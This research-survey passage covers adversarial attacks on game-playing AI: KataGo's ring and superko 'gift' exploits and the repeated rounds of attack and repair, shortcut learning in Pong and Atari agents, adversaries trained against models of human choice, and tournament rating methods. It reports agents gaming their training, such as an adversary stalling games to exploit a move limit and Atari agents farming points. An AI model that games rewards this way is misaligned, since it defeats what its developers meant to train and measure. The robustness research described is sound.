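Wu explained his theory of the error in the comments under the LessWrong post. In each layer of KataGo's convolutional network, a point on the board receives information only from its immediate surroundings, so information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

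Suppose the network counts a group's liberties by carrying a running total from stone to stone. A chain of black stones runs from stone A to stone D. A touches two empty points, D touches one, and the stones between them touch none. The total starts at two at A, stays at two along the stones between, and rises to three at D, which is correct.

If more stones without liberties of their own link D back to A, the group forms a ring. D's count of three then travels around the ring to A, where A's own two are added again to make five. After another lap, A's count is eight. The group still has three liberties, but the network now rates it as very safe.

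A programmer would prevent this by keeping a list of the points already counted. That takes extra memory and a more complicated calculation, and Wu suspects that KataGo's training gave the network too little reason to learn it. He estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for other reasons occur in less than 0.1% of games, so the simple count would almost always work. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. Wu was over 70% confident that this combination of local counting and rare examples was the main reason for the failure.

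The post's author doubted that Wu's theory fully explained the error, because KataGo solves other problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his theory, since KataGo fails consistently only when there is a large ring. He had also edited positions to leave a gap in the ring while keeping the inner group trapped. KataGo judged these correctly, so surrounding another group isn't enough to cause the error. It also made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring.

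These edits show that the closed ring matters, but not that the network passes counts from stone to stone. The unusual activations that Wang and colleagues found inside it also fit other explanations.

The poster had been certain that strong Go programs knew what a liberty was, because it is one of the first things a beginner learns. The poster and some commenters took the failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Wu's theory makes the failure less surprising. "The number of different empty points next to the group" and "the total of the counts from neighbouring stones" are both simple ideas, and ordinary games rarely reveal the difference between them. KataGo may have learned the second, whereas human beginners are taught the first as a rule and can apply it to a ring by counting each empty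 point once.

If Wu is right, it would be an exaggeration to say that KataGo never understood liberties, because it learned a substitute that gives the right answer in nearly every game. The adversary found a case where that substitute fails.

### A Go program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues tested the first half of Wu's theory by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A transformer can combine information from across the whole board in a single layer, so it doesn't have to count from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said in 2023 that he had no idea whether this would help.

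The researchers closely followed KataGo's training recipe, but started from scratch and used only games that the transformer played against itself, since training on KataGo's games could have taught it KataGo's mistakes. Training the 16-layer network took 563 days on a V100 graphics processor, less than 3% of their estimate for the KataGo network that the ring adversary first defeated. The transformer was weaker than KataGo with the same computing per move, but they estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

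At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a version of KataGo's ring adversary that had trained further against the transformer. The original ring adversary, which loses to novices and had never trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by trapping its ring by hand. The transformer misjudged ring positions even on an 11×11 board.

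The experiment shows that this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Convolution may still have made KataGo's weakness worse, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might avoid it. A transformer can also learn to count locally even though its design doesn't require it. The experiment doesn't rule out the second half of Wu's theory, the shortage of examples, because the transformer also learned from self-play, where large rings were presumably just as rare.

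Self-play is still a suspected cause of such weaknesses, partly because it can hide an error from both players. Suppose KataGo builds a vulnerable ring in a practice game. Its opponent, a copy of itself, also rates the ring as safe and doesn't attack it. The ring survives, KataGo wins, and training reinforces the wrong estimate. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent has little reason to explore if its only opponent plays at the same strength and reasons the same way.

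But they changed the network and kept self-play, so their experiment can't show that self-play is to blame. They also mention deep learning in general as a possible cause. A direct test would keep the network and change its opponents, for example by training it against a varied population of players, and then attack the resulting AI. They consider such methods promising but didn't test one.

One of the professional games also suggests a lack of practice. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, beat the transformer after opening with the "flying dagger", the complicated corner sequence that Shin used against KataGo. KataGo was also weak in this sequence until it trained on hand-built positions, which the transformer's training didn't include. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch and lost by four points. Human players also go wrong in the flying dagger, so the transformer's mistake was more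 understandable than losing a ring, but it probably had a similar cause.

### Watching the wrong paddle

An agent can learn the wrong idea even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent learns by playing against a simple built-in opponent whose paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions people can read as a series of simple comparisons. The Pong agent compared its paddle's height with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works well in the normal game, where the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be easier to follow.

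The researchers then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Both their readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play, because they had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. In Gleave and colleagues' running game, by contrast, the victim recovered when the opponent was hidden, because the sight of the opponent's body had been misleading it.

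An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might itself confuse an agent. But agents did badly too in a second version of the game that avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible and making it stand still after it returns the ball.

Importance maps, a popular method of explaining agents, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice. In Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game. But they did not show how the agent used that information.

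When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their agent's input, the agent learned to play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. It could therefore have learned to follow the ball all along, but its training had never required it to.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised a similar suspicion. It compared Pong agents trained against two handwritten opponents, one that always tracked the ball and another that tracked it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Agents trained against the constant tracker learned to score better, often reaching the 21 points needed to win. But they seemed to use that opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, which made them unsuitable for playing against people.

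Pong agents also learn to exploit this built-in opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that a standard agent perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen, which the opponent couldn't return. A high score in Pong can therefore depend both on using the opponent to track the ball and on hitting shots it can't return.

An agent may lose to an exploit because it doesn't understand the game or because it makes a mistake in a small part of it. To tell which, an evaluator can remove the feature that the agent's mistaken idea depends on and see how much skill is left. The Pong agents play no better than chance without the opponent's paddle, so there is little reason to credit them with understanding how to return a ball. KataGo still plays better than any human when there is no large ring on the board, so its mistake affects only a small part of its game, even though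 an opponent can make that part decide the result.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such weaknesses across many Atari games. They concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because making a game harder would lower people's scores too and so prove little.

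Atari's source code isn't public, so the researchers changed the numbers in the game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Frostbite, they lined up the moving ice blocks and held them still. In Space Invaders, they shifted the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels, a change people often don't notice.

The agents had trained on up to 200 million frames of each original game, equivalent to more than a month of continuous play at normal speed. The researchers tested them on altered versions without further training. They also recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

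| Players | Result in 15 altered games |
|---|---|
| People | Scores rose in 13, fell slightly in one and clearly in one |
| IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary neural-network agents | Score fell by more than half in 10 |
| Agents with readable decisions | Score fell by less than 30% in 9 |

People's scores clearly fell only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the altered version had a different maze. Some players may have got tired, and others may have memorised safe routes through the first maze, which would be a shortcut of their own. But the agents' scores in the same game fell much further.

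The comparison favours people because they played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and, unlike the agents, could keep learning as they played. The researchers also chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did worse with them, so the table doesn't show how often agents fail when someone simplifies a game at random.

Some agents may score lower in an altered game because of what the original game rewarded. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents earn more points by punching monkeys. One altered version removes the monkeys, so an agent that learned to punch them loses that source of points. Its lower score doesn't show that it misunderstood how to score in the original game.

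These objections don't explain why an agent would struggle to cross a road with no moving traffic or play worse when a shield has moved three pixels. But IMPALA's average score across a larger set of altered games was still higher than that of expert humans. An evaluator could call it superhuman based on its scores, which also support Blüml and colleagues' view that it doesn't adapt as people do.

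### Could an adversary do this to a person?

People also make systematic errors, and an adversary can learn to induce them. People play too slowly to supply the huge number of practice games needed to train such an adversary, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained it against a model of people instead. They collected records of people performing simple tasks and trained a neural network to predict those people's choices. They then froze the network, trained the adversary against it, and tested the adversary on real people.

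In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. It first rewarded the target square until people kept choosing it, then assigned the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to pick it. People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

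These people may not have been making a mistake. They saw only the rewards for the squares they chose, so it was sensible to prefer the one that seemed to give a reward more often. The second task had a right answer. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it placed more of the rare ones towards the end. People made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

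The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person could send money to the adversary, which received three times the amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned generous amounts at first to win people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

As in Go, an adversary worked best against the victim it had trained on. In the task with two squares, an adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm got the model of human choice to pick the preferred square only 58% of the time, while one trained against that model managed 76%. The second adversary's success rate fell to 70% with real people, perhaps because they differed from those who had supplied the data. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary may push the model into situations its training data didn't cover, where it no longer predicts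 human behaviour well. The adversary could then find a weakness that the model has but people don't.

That problem would probably be worse for a model of a Go or chess expert, whose choices are much harder to predict. In the comments under the LessWrong post, one commenter discussed such a model of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess champion. If somebody queried the model millions of times to find a winning trick, the commenter doubted that a person who then used the trick would really have beaten Carlsen. The post's author compared this to ordinary computer preparation, because a person still has to understand the trick and apply it in new positions, as Pelrine did with rings. The author made an exception for very simple tricks, such as playing two odd moves and waiting for Carlsen to have a stroke.

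The author also expected Carlsen's weaknesses to be so subtle that only another top grandmaster could use them. That is plausible, since many strong players have spent years looking for ways to beat him, but nobody has tested it. KataGo's ring adversary played about a million training games. A human expert playing one game an hour without a break would need 114 years to play that many. Nobody could freeze the expert's skill during that time, so the expert would start to defend rings after losing a few.

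## Does training against an exploit remove the weakness?

Suppose Drover's developers study its losses to Wren and train it further on the trapped bishop, and Drover stops taking the corner pawn. It may have learned to check whether its bishop can get out again, or only to leave that particular pawn alone. Replaying Wren's old games can't show which, because Drover would decline the pawn in either case. Evaluators can find out by offering the same pawn in a different corner. If Drover has learned to check the bishop's escape, it should decline there too.

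The old attack is the weakest test of a repair. Better tests keep training the old attacker against the repaired agent, or train a new attacker separately. If the repaired agent beats the old attack but loses to a close variant that a human would find no harder to counter, it has probably learned examples instead of the idea behind them. Evaluators should also tune the attackers to the repaired agent, because settings that beat one defence often fail against another, as *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* found.

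*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes an early, failed attempt to remove such a weakness. Researchers gave a victim in the simulated robot games more training against its adversary. The victim learned to beat that adversary but lost to a new one trained in the same way. It also got worse against ordinary opponents.

### KataGo practises with rings

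KataGo's main training run began to include ring positions in December 2022. KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote some by hand, based on the adversary's games, and 0.08% of practice games started from them. Go players online found other rings that the network misjudged, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

This small amount of training was enough to defend against the original adversary, which had won every game against the 2022 network without search. FAR AI reports that by May 2023, KataGo without search was able to beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%).

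Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised the adversary's win rate against the repaired program from 0% to 92%. This training used 8% as much compute as the defence and changed the adversary's strategy only slightly. They don't give a search setting for the 92%, although the amount of search greatly affects the result. Against the December 2023 network, the retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

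The repair had made the attack harder, though. The retrained adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that most versions of the attack had stopped working. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo with rings before, failed more than 20 times before he successfully copied this version at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he won by disguising his last threat against the ring as an ordinary capture of other stones.

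### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings. They hoped it would find a different attack, and it did.

The new attack uses a rule called superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without such a rule, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The attack works like this:

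1. The adversary has a dead group in KataGo's territory that needs one more eye to live.
2. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both.
3. The adversary captures them with a single stone.
4. KataGo would now like to capture that stone, but doing so would restore the board to how it stood before the gift, so superko forbids it.
5. The adversary completes its second eye, and the dead group is alive.

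Step 2 is baffling because the move would gain KataGo nothing even without superko, and a human would connect the stones instead. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. One plausible explanation is that superko almost never changes the best move, so training did little to teach the network about the rare positions where it does.

An adversary trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits or more. In one game, KataGo estimated a 98% chance of winning by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was harmless, and kept offering them. Its gifts at moves 344 and 366 each brought a dead group back to life, and it lost by 10.5 points.

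Deeper search largely defeats this attack, because the harm follows within a few moves of the gift and the adversary can't delay it, whereas a ring can be doomed many moves before its capture. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack only against KataGo without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. He needed KataGo to rate the area highly enough to play there, but not to search it deeply enough to find what would follow.

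The training on rings probably didn't create this weakness, because Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. Yet the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network examined only four positions per move. The adversary had apparently learned to steer one particular network into the error, and couldn't do the same to the 2022 network even though both had the weakness.

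The adversary also found an exploit in its own training. Practice games stopped at 900 moves, and the program then scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures and recaptures, and 59% of games reached the limit. The researchers worried that it was stalling in positions it would lose if play continued. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%. It fell to zero only when the researchers penalized stalling more than the heaviest possible defeat.

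### Another repair and another ring

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the retrained ring adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 ring adversary against the newly repaired network. After 293 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used, it was winning again, now building a larger, longer ring.

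| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 3% |
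| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The figure of 293 days leaves out the earlier training that the adversary started from. With that included, the total was 9% of KataGo's. But someone attacking a repaired program can usually start from the old attack, so 293 days is the realistic estimate of the training needed to get around a repair.

The larger-ring attack also worked against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically against that network. So the December network already had this weakness, but the earlier adversary had not exploited it. Pelrine beat the December network with a large ring at 4,096 visits on only his third attempt.

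These rings vary in size, in whether they have an eye, and in how many liberties the groups inside and outside have. KataGo had learned from training to handle some combinations of these features but not the rest, even though capturing the inner group in time is a defence against them all.

KataGo may have learned something general from the first set of ring positions that helped it learn from the second. The first set needed several hundred million training steps to take effect, and the second took effect much faster. However, the two attacks also differed, which could explain some or all of the difference in speed.

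### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu was trying to improve KataGo for everyone who uses it, and rings were a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues tried putting resistance to attack first. They started with the 2022 network and the original ring adversary, and trained each against the other in turn.

In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. In preliminary tests, a larger share of adversary games often made KataGo much weaker, while a much smaller share slowed its progress against the attack. Once KataGo's win rate stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They repeated this nine times.

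KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included those games. Training the defence took 282 V100 days for all nine rounds, far less than the 5,114 needed to train the adversaries.

The defence also failed in the end. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still used a ring, now around a small diamond of four stones. It also beat the versions of KataGo that had resisted the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8, so the earlier poor results didn't show that the defence had worked. Those adversaries had probably got stuck on a poor version of the strategy, and the researchers had cut some of the runs short to save compute.

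*Iterated adversarial training* describes two adversaries that the researchers trained separately from the nine rounds. One leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut the ring until KataGo fills one of its own last liberties. The other passes for its first few moves, though nobody is sure why, and then builds a fairly conventional ring. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

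The adversaries examined 600 positions per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, so they might have won by searching further. Tseng and colleagues checked this by switching off the adversaries' search. Without it, these two adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of games.

### Did KataGo become harder to beat?

Training against the exploit helped when the network searched deeply. The original adversary won 72% of games against the 2022 network at ten million visits, while the two separately trained attacks almost stopped working against the final network at 4,096 visits. At shallow search there was little sign of progress. One of the new adversaries was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 V100 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had reached that rate against the undefended network.

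There is also some evidence that KataGo learned more than the examples it trained on. In training, it never played the ring adversary built to beat the December 2023 network, but it got steadily better against that adversary over the first four rounds. After that it stopped improving.

The attackers' failure against deep search is weaker evidence than it looks, because more training might have helped them. The original adversary also failed against deep search until late in its training. The ninth adversary often won at 65,536 visits despite never training against more than 512, and the researchers couldn't predict which attacks would carry over to deeper search.

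The nine rounds also lowered KataGo's rating in normal play by about 107 points at 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so they would first look for ways to find attacks with less compute. Another option is to let the program keep learning while somebody tries to exploit it, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

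### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. It isn't clear how later networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

KataGo's developers have fixed some related problems in the search, according to the release notes collected in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). An April 2025 release makes the program properly examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, which should help against attacks that rely on an early pass. An October 2025 release added an experimental memory feature for analysing games. If a user shows KataGo a good move it had missed and then returns to an earlier position, the program is more likely to find that move itself. The feature is off by default, and it corrects the search without changing the network.

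KataGo made a larger change in August 2026, when it uploaded its first transformer networks to the main training run and began switching its practice games to them. Tseng and colleagues had built a transformer that also lost to rings, but it was trained with far less compute and without any of KataGo's special positions, so its losses don't show that the new networks are vulnerable. *ResTNet* (2024) reports more encouraging results for a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers, which greatly reduced the ring adversary's average success rate from 70%. But according to Tseng and colleagues, the test used positions from the old attack, and the network was still vulnerable to some of them.

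Nate Morse remarked that the ring attack no longer works against KataGo. He may well be right about the original attack, which had stopped working by 2023. But a new variant might still work, because the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had also learned to beat the original attack but lost to later variants.

### Training against a population

Developers can look for weaknesses throughout training instead of repairing them after an attack. Czempin and Gleave trained an agent against a group of opponents that were learning to beat it. The opponents had the same design and goal, and differed only in their random starting settings.

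The researchers used two small games. In one, Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with light beams. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to overtake an agent that had trained for 25 million steps by ordinary self-play. It needed almost twice as many to overtake an agent trained with 80 opponents.

This protection took 81 times as much training as a single agent, because each opponent trained for as long as the agent did. Adversaries that kept training eventually overtook the population-trained agents. By then, their results against the self-play agents had got worse, which the researchers attributed to instability in the adversaries' training.

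In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Adversaries found no successful attack on the self-play agents until the researchers let the players send each other meaningless signals. A perfect player would ignore these signals, but they could confuse the self-play aggressor. Training the aggressor against just two opponents made it much more robust, and using up to 16 had no clear further benefit.

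The number of opponents needed may depend on how many different strategies a game allows. Simple Push has a handful, while Go has a vast number, and 80 copies of KataGo that all overlook rings would help little as opponents. Czempin and Gleave measured how long an adversary had to train before it won, not exploitability itself, which would require the best possible attacker.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

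AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. The main agents had to do well against every opponent, including old versions of other agents. Exploiters only had to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole, and could be poor players otherwise. The main agents then practised against the strategies the exploiters found. This resembles the nine rounds in Go, except that several attackers trained while the main agents kept learning.

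The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind described in 2019 ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. DeepMind also reported that the exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But exploiters can also do badly because they have trouble learning, as some of the adversaries in the Go experiment did. A stronger test would be to freeze the finished agent and train a new adversary against it, with a large training budget and no limit on the number of games. Outsiders can't run this test on an unreleased program, and the human players couldn't probe it much either, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts.

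### Libratus repairs itself overnight

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, faced opponents who had time to look for weaknesses. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tried unusual bet sizes to see how it would react.

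Libratus had calculated its basic strategy for a simplified game with a limited choice of bets. If an opponent bet a different amount, treating it as the nearest prepared bet could be a serious mistake. Each night, the program calculated new strategies for the most important gaps the professionals' bets had revealed, so a bet size that worked against it one day might not work the next.

KataGo's repairs added training examples, from which the network had to learn a general rule. Libratus instead calculated an approximate equilibrium for the missing part of the game, covering the hands its opponents might hold there. The calculation didn't depend on opponents repeating their earlier mistakes, so the repair was less likely to create a new weakness elsewhere.

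Libratus won by about 0.147 big blinds per hand, a large margin for professional poker. The match doesn't show how much the overnight repairs contributed, because no version without them played the same people. Libratus also recalculated its strategy during the later betting rounds of each hand, which may have mattered more. The poker programs that Lisý and Bowling attacked lost mostly because they grouped similar hands together, and adding bet sizes wouldn't fix that.

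The professionals failed to find a lasting exploit in 20 days, which is good evidence that Libratus was hard for people to beat in that time. No one knows how exploitable it is in the full game, and Brown and Sandholm didn't release the program for others to attack.

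## Can ratings and tournaments tell skill from exploitation?

Most people judge a game-playing program by its place on a leaderboard, which reduces thousands of results to one number per player, usually an Elo rating. An adversary's rating can be almost any number, depending on which opponents it has played.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), he originally meant 1500 to be the median rating of players keen enough to join the US Chess Federation. If two players have ratings r_A and r_B, the system predicts

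P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. After each game, A's rating changes by

K × (result − P)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. A player on 1500 has a predicted chance of 3% against a player on 2104. With K at 32, an upset win earns 31 points and the expected loss costs only one.

An organiser who has all the results can fit every rating at once with the Bradley–Terry model. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the fitted ratings make each player's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. The fit doesn't depend on which opponents those wins came against, so very different sets of results can produce identical ratings.

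The formula also assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, then A must beat C at 100 to 1. In a cycle, C beats A instead. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version won every game against the program Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each player two extra numbers to describe its place in such cycles, the formula predicted all three favourites correctly. The extra numbers improve the predictions but don't show which player is best.

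### An expert, an adversary and an amateur

Suppose an expert program beats an amateur, an adversary beats the expert, and the amateur beats the adversary, each in 97% of games. A real expert would beat the amateur more often, but equal percentages keep the arithmetic simple.

At first only the expert and the amateur play. A win rate of 97% corresponds to a lead of 604 points, so if the amateur has 1500, the expert has 2104. Then the adversary joins. With the other two ratings held fixed, its own rating depends on how it divides its games between them:

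| Adversary's games against the expert | Against the amateur | Adversary's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2708 |
| 90% | 10% | 2423 |
| 50% | 50% | 1802 |
| 10% | 90% | 1181 |
| 0% | 100% | 896 |

The adversary plays the same way in every row. Based on the ratings in the first row, it should beat the amateur at odds of more than 1,000 to 1, but it loses 97% of those games.

A round robin balances the games between entrants because every pair plays equally often. Each of the three then wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and the expert's lead over the amateur disappears. But the ratings still depend on who enters. The next table shows the ratings if the organiser enters several copies of the expert and fits all the ratings together, with the experts fixed at 2000.

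| Copies of the expert | Adversary | Amateur | Predicted chance that the adversary beats the amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 2000 | 50% |
| 2 | 2086 | 1914 | 73% |
| 5 | 2229 | 1771 | 93% |
| 10 | 2338 | 1662 | 98% |

The true chance is 3% throughout. Ten copies of the amateur would instead put the expert at the top and the adversary at the bottom. That order also results from the choice of entrants, even though most people would consider it the right one.

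Several different Go programs that all misjudge rings would raise the ring adversary's rating in much the same way as copies of one program. The problem also affects developers who use ratings to decide what to build. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that when developers maximise Elo, Elo's sensitivity to redundant entries could bias which models they select.

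### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that doesn't change when copies of a player are added. The method first converts each win rate p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 97% becomes +3.48, 3% becomes −3.48 and 50% becomes 0.

In Nash averaging, two imaginary people each pick an entrant from the results table, possibly at random. Each person earns the log odds of their entrant beating the other's. This is a zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium, which gives every entrant a probability of being picked. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. An entrant's Nash average is its average log odds of beating an opponent drawn with these probabilities.

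In the example, each of the three players gets a probability of one third. The adversary's Nash average is

⅓ × 3.48 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−3.48) = 0

and the other two also get zero. If the organiser enters ten copies of the expert, the copies share the expert's third, with one thirtieth each, and every average stays at zero. Filling the tournament with victims no longer helps the adversary.

The drawback is that an expert, an amateur and an adversary that loses to amateurs all tie. The tie is correct in the sense that each of them loses to somebody, but it doesn't help anyone looking for a strong opponent or a good teacher. The probabilities don't measure skill either. If the expert improves until it beats the amateur 99.9% of the time, all three still tie, and the adversary's probability rises from a third to a half.

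A small change in results can also change Nash averages abruptly. Suppose the expert's developers train it against the adversary. If the expert then wins 49% of their games, the three players remain tied. At 51%, the expert beats everybody and gets all the probability in the equilibrium, and the amateur's Nash average drops from 0 to −3.48 although none of the amateur's results have changed. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump like this.

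A more serious problem for detecting exploits is that the method compares only the players in the table. Before anyone trained the adversary, the table contained only the expert and the amateur, and the expert would have come first with no sign of the weakness it already had. The equilibrium protects against every mixture of those players, but exploitability depends on every strategy the game allows, including those nobody has tried.

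The same method can rate agents on tasks instead of against each other by treating the tasks as opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs, which suggested that the usual selection of games had favoured the programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that requiring a rating to ignore duplicate tasks is very restrictive and has some counter-intuitive effects.

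### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works for two players with opposed interests. In games with more players or partly shared interests, there may be many unrelated equilibria and no obvious way to choose between them. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium.

Imagine a referee who draws a strategy for every player from a joint distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could gain on average by ignoring the referee and always using one particular strategy instead. For each strategy s, let

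d(s) = average of (payoff from using s − payoff from the strategy drawn)

with the other players following the referee. The method chooses the distribution that makes the largest d(s) as small as possible. The strategies that reach this maximum receive it as their rating. The method then keeps those ratings fixed and repeats the procedure for the remaining strategies. No rating is ever above zero.

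Adding a copy of a strategy, or a random mixture of existing strategies, leaves all deviation ratings unchanged. Marris and colleagues tested this on a variant of rock-paper-scissors by filling the pool with mixtures. A simple average of results ranked scissors first when most of the mixtures were close to paper, and rock first when the mixtures were evenly spread. Deviation ratings tied all the strategies in both cases.

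In two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, deviation ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant, so they offer no advantage over Nash averaging. The expert, the adversary and the amateur all get zero again, whether the pool contains one expert or ten, and an adversary missing from the pool still has no effect on the ratings.

The method is more useful for comparing language models across tasks. Marris and colleagues took results on 18 tasks from August 2024 and set up a three-player game. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task and earns more when the models' scores on it are further apart. Four models tied for first place, each good at something different. A tie describes four specialists fairly, but the method also treats an adversary that is only good at beating one program as a specialist.

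### Language models at the chessboard

Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena in August 2025 to compare language models through games. It opened with a chess exhibition for eight models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, this was a knockout with at most four games per match, which is far too few to rank the models. The leaderboard came from a separate round robin. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred games between every pair of models, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports "40+".

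The platform's paper, *Game Arena* (2026), also reports 40 games per pair for chess, with Elo ratings fitted to all the results. If two models each win 20 of their 40 games, the 95% interval for the true win rate is 34% to 66%, which corresponds to a rating difference of up to about 117 points in either direction. Results against the other entrants narrow this range, but only if the models' strengths fit on a single scale.

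Even those 40 games would be less informative if models repeated a few memorised openings. *Confident at the moment of action* describes a variant of the contest that addresses this by starting each game from one of the 20 most popular pairs of first moves. The paper also notes that Game Arena measures only outcomes, such as wins, chips or votes. A model that loses because it can't write down a legal move therefore scores the same as one that gets checkmated.

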